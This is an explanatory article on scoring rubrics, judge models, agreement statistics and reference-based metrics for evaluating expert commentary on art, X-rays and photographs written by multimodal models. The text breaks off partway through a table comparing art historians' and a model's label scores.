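# Scoring Rubrics for Open-Ended Expert Commentary by Multimodal Models

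## What is a scoring rubric, and what is expert commentary?

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with rules for turning the judgment on each criterion into a score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and oral presentations. AI researchers also use them to mark what models write, mostly where no answer key exists. Expert commentary, which has no answer key, is free-form writing or speech in which a specialist describes, interprets or judges an image, a recording or a performance. Multimodal models, which take in pictures or video as well as text, now write it too, so people who build benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) have to decide when one commentary is better than another.

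### Expert commentary

A caption for a painting might read "plum branch, ink on paper". A curator writing an appreciation of the same painting points out notable brushwork, explains what the plum meant to the painting's first owners, and shows where in the picture that meaning is visible. *CArtBench* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese art, includes a task of writing long appreciations of this kind, which are meant to be culturally grounded and well supported by visual evidence.

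For a chest X-ray, the expert commentary is the radiologist's report. Suppose a doctor sends a patient with a cough for an X-ray and asks whether it shows pneumonia. "Yes" would be a factual answer. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) recounts that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists expects more. The radiologist should answer the doctor's question and, when describing an abnormality, give a likely diagnosis or a short list of possible ones. The conclusion should explain what the findings mean together instead of repeating them.

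Coaches who watch a filmed climb or dance talk about how the person moves, as in the spoken critiques included in *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), a large video dataset. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), a study of rock climbing, distinguishes feedback, or targeted guidance an athlete can act on, from the commentary that accompanies a competition. Both fit the broader definition above, but a coach's notes include a judgment of the performance and usually a way to improve it.

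The curator, the radiologist and the coach all select, interpret and judge, and a caption or a factual answer requires little of this. Selection is easier to overlook than interpretation or judgment, because much of it consists of leaving things out. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter. The study used 200 reports on CT scans of cancer patients, and compared the original radiologists' closing summaries with summaries from a general-purpose language model. The model's summaries averaged 75 words and six separate points, compared with 41 words and three points for the radiologists' summaries. Radiologists rated the model's text slightly more complete and about as correct. But the radiologists who wrote the originals gave it 1.30 out of 3 for conciseness, against 2.75 for their own summaries. They strongly preferred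 their own, and radiologists who had not written any of the summaries also strongly preferred the originals. The cancer doctors who read such reports showed no clear preference and found the longer text a little clearer, so how much an expert should leave out depends partly on who is reading.

Two short commentaries, both invented, make the differences easier to see. The painting is invented as well: a work in ink on paper from China's Yuan dynasty (1271–1368), showing a single plum branch in flower with snow lying on it. Here is commentary A:

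> This Tang dynasty ink painting shows a plum branch in blossom. The brushwork is masterly and full of life. Snow lies along the branch as the flowers open. The plum stands for resilience because it blooms in winter, when other plants are bare.

And commentary B:

> A branch of plum blossom, painted in ink, reaches across the paper from the lower left. It divides into finer twigs, with flowers in small clusters towards the tips. The dark wood stands out against the pale ground, and the empty space around it makes the picture feel calm. The eye moves easily along the branch from one cluster to the next.

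Commentary A offers an interpretation and ties it to something visible in the picture. It also makes a bad dating mistake, since the Tang dynasty ended in 907, more than 350 years before the Yuan began, and its praise of the brushwork would fit almost any admired painting. Commentary B has no such error and reads smoothly, but it leaves out what the plum means and when the artist worked. A reader who cares most about accuracy may prefer B, while one who wants to understand the painting may well overlook A's dating mistake. If a judge is asked only which text is better, the judge has to decide which of these priorities matters more.

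### The parts and forms of a rubric

A rubric puts those priorities in writing. The practice comes from educational assessment, where specialists who scored students' compositions began to call their scoring rules "rubrics." James Popham, an assessment specialist, suspected that they passed over "scoring guide" because it was too easy to understand. "Rubric" had earlier meant a section heading, after the large red letters (Latin *ruber*, red) with which monks opened the major sections of the books they copied. Popham tells this history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), an article for teachers.

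Popham gives a rubric three parts: the criteria, a definition of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. Rubrics for commentary usually group the criteria into *dimensions*, which are qualities scored separately, such as factual accuracy or depth of interpretation. A judge may rate a dimension on an *ordinal scale*, a set of ordered levels such as 1 to 5 whose steps need not be equal in size. A *level descriptor* states what a commentary must show to earn a given level. For example, the descriptor for level 3 on interpretation might be "gives a meaning for the subject but doesn't connect it to anything in the picture". Instead of a scale, a rubric can use a *checklist criterion*, a single statement about the commentary that the judge marks as met or not met. The scoring strategy determines how the judgments become a result, for instance a weighted sum or a separate score for each dimension.

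Some educators use the word "rubric" only for instruments with a written description of each performance level, and call a bare list of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, adapt a scheme from education with three degrees of detail. In *holistic* scoring, the judge gives one overall mark. In *analytic* scoring, the judge marks each dimension separately. In *atomic* scoring, quality is broken down into minimal statements, and the judge decides only whether each one is met. Chen and colleagues regard holistic scoring as a forerunner of the true rubric because it doesn't divide quality into parts.

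A holistic judge might give commentary A 3 out of 5, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it lost two points for its date or for its vague praise. With analytic scoring, the same judge could rate it low on accuracy and high on interpretation. An atomic rubric would list statements such as "dates the painting to the Yuan dynasty" and "supports a symbolic reading with a visible detail", and A would fail the first and pass the second. Finer division makes faults easier to find, but it also makes the score depend more on whoever wrote the list, since a good remark that matches no statement earns no points.

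### Judge models, reliability and construct validity

Human experts can apply a rubric, but their time is expensive and a benchmark may contain thousands of commentaries. Researchers therefore often use a *judge model*, a language or multimodal model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three jobs for such a model: choosing the better of two texts, rating one text on a numerical scale, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.

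*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that manages scoring with both scales and checklists. The program sends the judge model a commentary and one criterion with its permitted answers, and the model returns one of those answers with a sentence or two of explanation. Each criterion is sent separately to reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences the verdict on another. Three judge models and ten criteria therefore require thirty requests for a single commentary. The program also shuffles the order of the answers, because many models favour certain positions in a list, and it allows the verdict "cannot assess". Finally, it applies the scoring rule. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the explanations do not replace a human check, because the model produces them after the fact.

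Commentary on images is also difficult to evaluate because a judge model that receives only text cannot tell whether snow lies on the plum branch. It needs the picture or an expert's notes on it.

Rubric scores can go wrong in two ways, whether a person or a model assigns them. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. A scale is unreliable if two curators separately give commentary A a 2 and a 5, or if a judge model scores it differently from one day to the next. In a spot check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two runs of one judge model on the same 82 questions gave the same verdict on 71. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. If two judges rate "depth of interpretation" by counting words, they will agree every time, but commentary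 B, with 70 words and no interpretation, will score higher than commentary A, with 55 words.

Popham saw the same tension in schools. In the ASCD article, he complains about criteria that fit only one test question. He suggests that test publishers may like them because scoring is quicker and scorers are more likely to agree, but such criteria do not capture the essentials of the skill. Scoring must still be reliable, because a mark that changes at random cannot measure anything, but reliability alone is not enough.

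Even a good match with human ratings doesn't show that a judge is assessing quality. One of the datasets in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* contains human ratings of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by forum users and some by ChatGPT. Rao and Callison-Burch built a predictor that was given only the source of each answer, not its text. It matched the human rating 68.1% of the time. Three language models that were given the text matched it between 65.0% and 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the predictor.

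### Measuring agreement

The correlation between two judges' scores can be a misleading measure of reliability because it can be high even when the judges never give the same score. Suppose two judges rate three commentaries from 1 to 5. The first gives 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives 3, 4 and 5. The second judge's scores are always one level higher, so the two sets of scores rise together and their correlation is a perfect 1.

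*Weighted kappa* takes the size of each disagreement into account and compares the total with what chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data*, explain chance by way of loaded dice: each judge rolls a die that lands on each level as often as that judge actually uses it. As a formula,

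weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. In the example every gap is one level, so the observed disagreement is 1 under either scheme. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over all nine pairings of the first judge's three scores with the second's. The squared gaps average 2.33, which gives a quadratic kappa of 1 − 1/2.33, or 0.57. The unsquared gaps average 1.22, which gives a linear kappa of only 0.18.

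The choice of weights matters on real data too. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated the same exercises from 1 to 5, and one set of ratings yields a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The authors call the lower figure "moderate" agreement and the higher one "substantial", so a kappa is hard to interpret without its weighting scheme.

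The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between judges or random error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, separate a consistency version, which ignores a constant gap between judges, from an absolute-agreement version, which counts the gap as error. In the example, the variance between commentaries is 1, the variance between the two judges' averages is 0.5, and there is no residual variance, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when judges differ systematically. Both versions treat the levels as numbers with equal steps, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

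| Measure, for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5 | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.18 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.67 |

Which of these to trust depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* distinguishes between using scores to rank and comparing them with a cut-off. A generous judge doesn't harm a ranking if the same judge scores everything. But if level 4 means "as good as a curator", a judge who scores one level too high can pass commentary that should fail.

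Gaps of this kind are common with judge models. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested one on 100 chatbot conversations. On the four ordinal criteria, it ranked the conversations much as the reference ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, but it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time and was too lenient overall. In their later study of decision models, by contrast, all three main language-model judges scored lower on average than the human raters on six of seven datasets with ordinal scales. The gap was widest on essays by language learners, where people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels and no language model put more than 4.2% there. Because judges can be too lenient or too harsh, benchmark developers have to measure the error for their own judge and rubric.

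Low coefficients also need careful interpretation. Vanbelle and colleagues stress that reliability, in the statistician's narrower sense, is the ability to tell items apart, so it depends on how varied the items are. In the radiology study, the independent radiologists' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was 0.03 for correctness and 0.67 for conciseness. Phadke and colleagues attribute the low figures to legitimate differences in clinical judgment. That may be right, but the average correctness rating was at least 2.80 out of 3 for every type of summary, which left very little variation for the raters to agree on. The summaries differed widely in conciseness.

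## Why not compare the model's text with an expert's?

If an expert has already written about every item in a benchmark, a program can score the model's commentary without a rubric. It compares the commentary with the expert's text, the *reference commentary*, and gives a higher score to a closer match. Such programs are called *reference-based metrics*. They cost little to run, are easy to repeat, and are common. *References Matter* (2025) found the word-overlap metric ROUGE in 79% of the summarization papers it surveyed, and CArtBench reports overlap scores for its art appreciations.

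### How the metrics work

The simplest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which researchers mainly use for translation, counts how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in the expert's text and penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1.

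Suppose a curator writes about the plum painting, "The plum stands for resilience because it blooms in winter." One model writes, "The plum stands for wealth because it blooms in summer." Eight of its ten words match in order, so it scores 0.8, although the meaning and the season are both wrong. Another model writes, "Flowering in snow, this tree was an emblem of endurance." A curator would probably accept that sentence, but only "in" matches, so it scores 0.1.

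Embedding metrics are less dependent on wording. A language model converts a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two whole commentaries, their *cosine similarity* is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore works on smaller units. It makes an embedding for each word or part of a word in its context, pairs it with the closest one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Researchers often rescale the result so that 0 is the score they would expect for unrelated texts.

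Learned metrics use a model trained to score how closely two texts match in meaning. BLEURT, for example, was trained to measure whether two texts are as equivalent as good translations of each other. Two critiques of the same photograph are almost never that close, so BLEURT's scores for critiques are negative and useful only when compared with each other.

A model's comment can be close in meaning to an expert's and still lack what makes the expert's useful. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* gives the example of a coach who writes, "Try planting your foot earlier to stay balanced." The reply "Your balance could be improved" is close in meaning, but doesn't tell the athlete what to do.

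A judge model can also make the comparison. In *StreamCoach* (2026), a sports-coaching study, the judge reads the expert's feedback and the model's, and grades the match from 0 to 5. A generic evaluation gets 1, and feedback that reverses the coach's main verdict gets 0. This handles paraphrase and vague advice much better than counting words. But the judge never sees the video, so it can't credit a true remark that the coach didn't make.

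### Why good commentaries differ

Even experts who agree on everything may write differently. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reference reports in up to twelve ways, for instance by condensing the normal findings into one line. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and found only six that could have led a doctor to a different clinical decision. Yet the models' scores changed. On GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to match findings, one model's chest X-ray report scored 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against the condensed version. On one dataset and metric, the model Libra beat the model CheXOne by a statistically significant margin with the original references, but lost by a significant margin under six of the twelve kinds of rewriting and tied under four.

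Experts also choose different things to write about. One curator may discuss the brushwork of the plum branch and another its symbolism, and rewording won't make their texts match. Benchmark designers can collect several references and count only the best match, but this helps only if one expert made the same point as the model. Comparing texts also can't reveal what both leave out, as *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out for X-ray findings.

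Schwartz and colleagues also tested how well metrics match the judgment of radiologists, who had counted the errors in 200 candidate reports on 50 X-rays. When two reports on the same X-ray were compared, BLEU gave the one with fewer errors the higher score 45.1% of the time and ROUGE-L 50.2%, no better than chance. The dataset's creators had chosen candidates that scored highly on automatic metrics, which probably made them harder for such metrics to tell apart. But on the same reports, GREEN scored the one with fewer errors higher 73.9% of the time.

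Comparison with a reference can work on art too, at least for plain description. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, asked art history students to compare models' descriptions of 100 works from the US National Gallery of Art. Overall, the students' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.05 with BLEU, 0.21 with a version of ROUGE-L, and 0.60 with PoSh, a metric that breaks both texts into objects, attributes and relations and uses a language model to check whether each one occurs in the other text. However, the models were told to avoid interpretation, and the references were exhaustive descriptions for people who cannot see the works. A missing detail is a fault in such a description, but a curator writing an appreciation leaves out most details on purpose.

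### The photo-critique study

The fullest test of similarity scores on this kind of writing is in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026). They used 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers share a picture and ask for feedback, each with the three critiques that forum members had voted highest. The critics are not certified experts, and Ghiasvand and colleagues describe their comments as often partial, casual and uneven in quality. The study therefore compares models with everyday feedback on photographs, which may be quite different from professional criticism.

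The comparison covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and eight models with openly available weights, ranging from 7 to 397 billion parameters. The eight prompts differed in the requested length, the number of critiques per request, whether the model should write as an experienced photographer, and whether it received a list of aspects to cover. The main prompt asked for an experienced photographer's critique in 50 to 150 words, with no list. Two variants asked for 30 to 60 or 20 to 45 words, which is closer to the length people write. Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 have similarity scores for the main prompt only.

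Each model wrote three critiques of every photograph. The researchers compared each one with all three human critiques, kept the best match, and averaged the results. If a critique scored 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 against the three people, only the 0.20 counted. For a human baseline, they scored each person's critique the same way against the other two. Each model critique was therefore compared with three human critiques and each human critique with only two, but correcting for this didn't move any model across the baseline.

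| Metric, main prompt | Nine models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |

Every model scores at or below the human baseline on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and above it on the other two metrics. Researchers who used only embedding cosine could conclude that all nine models resemble the human critics more than the critics resemble one another, but they could conclude the opposite if they used only BERTScore. The human critiques also had little in common with each other. On 8% of the posts, they matched less well on BERTScore than unrelated texts would.

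Length strongly affected the scores. People wrote 54 words on average, and the models wrote 101 to 151 under the main prompt. When Google's Gemma-4-31B had a minimal prompt with no length limit, it averaged 381 words and scored 0.101 on ROUGE-L and −0.073 on BERTScore. When it had to write 20 to 45 words, it averaged 37 and scored 0.163 and 0.175, both above the human baseline. Some of that gain may be real, because a model with so few words has to choose what to mention, as people do. But changing the requested length was enough to reverse the comparison with people.

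In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with short text answers to Reddit questions. One version of BERTScore seemed to separate five models by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but the gap shrank to 0.09 after they controlled for length. Cosine similarity between embeddings easily distinguished real answers from answers to other questions, yet gave all five models almost the same score.

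Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested whether the similarity came from looking at the photograph. On 500 posts, they kept the title and text but gave the models the wrong photograph or none at all. The correct photograph raised embedding cosine by about 0.10 over the wrong one, but by only about 0.03 over the post's text alone. The text can already suggest what to discuss, as when someone asks whether a scene is too dark. Under the main prompt, critiques based on the wrong photograph scored 0.503 to 0.544, close to the 0.514 for agreement among people. The photograph helped the strongest models more, adding 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and 0.094 for Kimi-K2.6, while one small model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, scored slightly higher without it.

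### What the judge models preferred

Four judge models then chose between a model's critique and a person's. For each pair, the judge saw the photograph, the post and the two critiques in random order, without their sources, and decided which would be more useful to the photographer. This table gives the percentage of 100 pairs in which each judge chose the model's critique, under the main prompt:

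| Critique by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |

For the two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the result depends almost entirely on the judge, and preferences range from 9% to 81%. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour the small models because developers trained many open models on its output, and judge models tend to score text that resembles their own more highly. All four judges preferred the stronger models' text to the people's, by a wide margin for Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

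The judges preferred the models' critiques partly for their length. When the models had to write 30 to 60 words, the share of pairs they won fell by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. Under this limit, Claude Opus 5, as a judge, usually chose the human critique over those of Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B, but Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 still won most of their pairs with every judge.

The judges agreed far better when they rated how similar the two critiques were in substance, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). Any two judges were within one point of each other on 98% of pairs. Each model's average was between 2.06 and 2.65, where 2 means "mostly different". Two human annotators gave 150 pairs an average rating of 2.59. They were within one point of each other on 73.6% of pairs, with a modest Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. The judges were within one point of them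 on 73.0% to 85.9% of pairs. Because most ratings are near 2, it is easy to come within a point, so the 98% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Still, the judges seem to have read the critiques in much the same way and disagreed about what makes one useful.

### More thorough, or less selective?

The models' critiques covered much more than people's did. Ghiasvand and colleagues searched the critiques for words related to seven aspects of a photograph. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, lighting in 23% and mood in 10.5%. Under the main prompt, every model mentioned composition in over 97%, lighting in at least 61% and mood in at least 61%. Limiting critiques to 30 to 60 words only partly reduced the difference, and the seven models tested still mentioned composition in more than 91%.

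The word search exaggerates the difference because it misses comments made in plain language. One critic told a photographer that a butterfly picture was "a bit tight on the left side", which comments on composition without using any of the listed words. When GPT-4o labelled 200 posts instead, it found mood in 49% of human critiques, compared with 13% for the word search. The models still covered more, with mood appearing in 80% to 95% of their critiques.

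GPT-4o also rated how deeply each critique dealt with each aspect. An aspect got 0 if the critic didn't mention it, 1 for a bare mention, 2 for a specific observation about the picture, and 3 if the critic added advice or detailed analysis. People averaged 0.86 and the seven models 1.30 to 1.78. But selective critics get lower averages because the aspects they leave out count as 0. By GPT-4o's count, people mentioned 45% of the aspects on average and the models 64% to 78%. Dividing the depth scores by these shares gives about 1.9 for people and 2.0 to 2.3 for the models on the aspects they did mention. Most of the difference in average depth therefore comes from the models mentioning more aspects.

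The models may be more thorough. A volunteer on a forum may stop after one remark for lack of time, and a photographer may be glad to hear about the light as well as the framing. The strongest models also found many of the same faults as the human critics. The owner of the butterfly picture already knew that it was out of focus and asked about the composition. Qwen3.5-397B criticized the flat grey background and the tight crop, as the human critics had.

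But a good critic also leaves out what doesn't matter, and there are signs that the models, especially the smaller ones, fail to do this. Two small models discussed the butterfly's focus anyway, and one praised the central framing that people had advised changing. Another photographer wondered whether the blur in a night scene was a mistake. People explained what had caused it, while two small models praised it as a way of creating depth. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The models also repeated themselves. Under the main prompt, three critiques of one photograph by the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.44 for critiques by three people. One person writing three critiques would probably repeat a lot too.

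The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because the critics may have been brief out of skill or out of haste. Readers also differ in how much detail they want, as the radiologists and cancer doctors did in the study by Phadke and colleagues. A better test would use critiques by recognized experts and ask photographers which advice improved their next picture.

### What a rubric would have to capture

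Similarity scores largely miss factual errors. Correcting the wrong dynasty in commentary A changes one word out of 55, so the number of words it shares with a curator's text can rise by at most one. A rubric can make the date a separate criterion, and a judge who sees the picture can also check the visual claims. Schwartz and colleagues do something similar for X-rays without a reference report. A model estimates from the image how likely each finding on a list is, and a program compares the report's claims with those estimates. This method picked the report with fewer errors 73.1% of the time, about as often as GREEN did.

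A rubric for photo critiques would also have to cover whether the critic answered the photographer's question, recognized the main flaw as a flaw, and gave advice the photographer could use. The climbing study covers part of this with separate scales for specificity (how precisely feedback describes the movement) and actionability (whether the athlete can act on it).

Selectivity is harder to score. If a rubric gives credit for every aspect a critic mentions, longer critiques will tend to score higher, as they did on GPT-4o's depth ratings. To reward selectivity, someone has to decide which points matter, and the rubric has to favor critiques that make those points and leave out the rest.

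## How do authors decide what to score?

To decide what to score, rubric authors can turn the concepts of a theory into dimensions, study how experts write and judge, or list what a good commentary on a single picture should contain.

### From a theory of art

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 7,410 artworks, each with an expert critique in Chinese and English, for testing whether models understand art from different cultures. It builds on a method that the art historian Erwin Panofsky published in 1939, which divides the interpretation of a picture into three levels. A viewer first recognizes forms and objects, then identifies conventional themes and symbols, and finally works out what the picture expresses about the culture and philosophy behind it.

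Yu and colleagues wanted levels that would separate different abilities in models, so they turned the three strata into five levels. Medium and technique got a level of their own, because recognizing them takes training that recognizing a branch does not. So did historical context, which Panofsky had spread over the second and third strata. Their paper happens to use a plum-blossom painting as its example, and the levels fit the invented Yuan painting just as well:

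| Level | Source in Panofsky | What a critic might say about the plum painting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | First stratum | A flowering branch crosses a pale ground |
| 2. Technical analysis | Skills that the first stratum takes for granted | The artist used ink wash on paper |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Second stratum | The plum stands for resilience |
| 4. Historical context | Second and third strata | The work dates from the Yuan dynasty |
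| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | Third stratum | The brushwork has "spirit resonance", a central idea in Chinese painting theory |

To choose the dimensions for each level, the researchers surveyed the literature on each of eight groups of work, which they call traditions. For Chinese painting they drew on the Six Principles of the sixth-century critic Xie He, and for Indian art on *rasa*, a theory of aesthetic emotion. They then tagged a sample of expert critiques to see which categories recurred, and revised the list in two rounds with trained annotators. The final list has 25 to 30 dimensions for each tradition, or 225 in all. Only the 30 Chinese dimensions apply to a Chinese painting. Some dimensions, such as color palette, appear under more than one tradition, so the 225 include duplicates.

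A theory helps authors include things that a hurried critic might skip. Commentary B, for example, stays almost entirely on the first level, which a judge using this framework would notice at once. But Panofsky developed the method on Renaissance art, and it may suit some traditions better than others. An Islamic geometric pattern, for instance, may have no conventional story to decode. Yu and colleagues address this by filling the five levels with concepts specific to each tradition. They report that difficulty rises from the first level to the fifth in every tradition, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the traditions' profiles. This correlation is limited support, because each profile has only five points and any two series that move steadily in the same direction will correlate strongly. The researchers also say they have not formally calibrated the levels across cultures.

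Each expert critique had to cover at least 70% of the dimensions for its tradition, or 21 of 30 for Chinese art and 18 of 25 for Western art. The researchers chose this threshold after a pilot in which critiques below it usually contained little about symbolism, history or philosophy. Writers revised, or the researchers dropped, 127 image-critique pairs that fell short. A minimum for the upper three levels would have addressed the thin coverage more directly. The overall threshold also excludes an essay devoted to one symbol. The English critiques average 280 words, so one that covers 21 dimensions has about 13 words for each.

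Annotators agreed fairly well on which dimensions a critique covered. On a sample of 90 critiques from five traditions, unweighted Cohen's kappa for these yes-or-no judgments was 0.80 for the lower two levels and 0.72 for the upper three. Commentary B shows why the upper levels are harder to agree on. One annotator might count its remark that the empty space "makes the picture feel calm" as artistic conception, a fifth-level dimension, while another might see only a comment on layout.

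This kind of agreement is about whether a topic is present, not whether the critic got it right or whether it deserved a mention. Commentary A, for example, discusses the painting's period but names the wrong dynasty.

### When experts write to the list

The VULCA-Bench experts knew the dimensions before they wrote their critiques. Their instructions told them to cover all five levels and meet the threshold, and they marked which dimensions they had covered as they went. The benchmark therefore has a clear record of what each writer meant to include, but the critiques can't show whether the list of dimensions describes good criticism. If nearly all the critiques discuss composition and technique, that may be because the instructions required it.

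The same problem affects comparisons between models and experts. Yu and colleagues measured models with a coverage rate, the share of a tradition's dimensions for which a program finds matching keywords in the text. On 336 artworks from seven traditions, five models covered between 58.2% and 72.4%. All five did much better on the lower two levels (78% to 89%) than on the upper three (41% to 58%). Some of this gap probably reflects the models' ignorance of symbolism and history, but some may come from the keyword matching, which agreed with a separate check of meaning 94% of the time on the lower levels and 81% on the upper ones. Keyword matching can miss a critic who discusses spirit resonance without using the term, and it can credit a model that uses the term without understanding it. GPT-4o repeated the Chinese phrase for spirit resonance in its critique of a Song dynasty landscape, but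 never said where in the picture to find it. An expert's correction pointed to the layered mist, the varied brushstrokes and the areas left empty.

In another experiment, the researchers gave models expert critiques as examples before asking for a new one, and coverage fell. DeepSeek-VL2 went from 98.5% without examples to 57.8% with three, and GPT-4o from 99.8% to 84.3%. Two Claude models lost less than two percent. Coverage started higher than in the first test because this experiment used only Chinese and Western art, for which the keyword lists are fuller. Yu and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt distracted the models, or that they copied the form of the examples without the reasoning. The models may instead have copied the experts' selectivity. Experts could leave out up to 30% of the dimensions, and a model that imitates them will lose coverage even if its criticism improves.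 This can't be the whole explanation for DeepSeek-VL2, which fell well below the experts' 70% minimum. Still, a measure on which an expert may score 70% and a model without examples nearly 100% is a poor guide to who writes better criticism. Yu and colleagues call the coverage rate a coarse diagnostic and leave fuller scoring to a companion study with three tiers.

### From disagreements between readers

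A list of dimensions is easier to test against judgments made by people who had not seen it. The best-known attempt to build a list from such judgments is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), which collected grades from 53 readers on 300 essays by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers did not try to align the readers' standards, because they wanted to see how much educated people differ when they judge on their own.

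The readers differed a great deal. Of the nine possible grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the tastes of individual readers, although the readers also shared a substantial core of agreement about which papers were better.

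To make sense of the rest, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden influences behind a large table of correlations. Suppose some readers care most about ideas and others about spelling. The first group will tend to give high grades to the same papers, and the second group to a different set. Grades will then correlate more strongly within each group than between the groups, so the analysis can identify the groups even if no reader explains their grades. The researchers found five such "schools of thought".

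An earlier study shows why they needed so many readers and papers. Torgerson and Green (1950) applied a similar method to 20 readers and 38 essays in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*. They found strong general agreement and three weak groups, but couldn't rule out that the groups were due to chance.

Factor analysis finds the groups, but people have to name what each group values. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014), a review essay on Diederich's work, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. Diederich later turned them into a rubric with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale, which researchers used for more than two decades. He had to decide how to get from five factors to eight weighted criteria, because the statistics alone could not settle it.

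Several writing scholars, including Haswell, had criticized the 1961 study for reducing a reader's rich response to a few headings. Haswell is more sympathetic in the 2014 essay. Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers discuss their disagreements, but others used it to pass and fail students. A benchmark score is closer to the second use. A shared word such as "organization" can help two curators find out why they disagree about a commentary, even if the word is too vague to support a reliable number.

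The method can also miss a quality that all readers value equally, because that quality doesn't separate one group from another. For example, if every curator marks down a wrong date by the same amount, an analysis of their disagreements might never produce a dimension for factual accuracy, even though the curators consider it essential.

### From what experts have written

Researchers can also work from published criticism. *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi, 2025), an earlier project by the lead author of VULCA-Bench, uses a collection of 163 commentaries by nine art historians on the "Twelve Months", a series of Chinese court paintings by the eighteenth-century Italian artist Giuseppe Castiglione. The historians wrote for catalogs, journals and books and had never seen the framework, so their texts are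 free of the circularity in VULCA-Bench.

The researchers scored the commentaries using 38 labels in three groups: the critic's stance (such as historical research or high praise), the aspects of the painting that the critic discusses, and the quality of the argument. They describe these features as extracted from the experts' commentaries, but the labels also draw on Xie He, Panofsky and other theorists, on museum cataloging standards, and on advice from curators. A language model estimated how well each label fitted each text by giving a probability between 0 and 1 for the statement "This text is about...", completed with the label. The researchers then grouped the commentaries into five types of critic, such as the historically focused critic and the critic of technique and style.

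This procedure can show which parts of a theory experts use, but it can't find a quality that has no label. And its results are odd in places:

| Label | Art historians | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Historical context | 0.676 | 0.650 |
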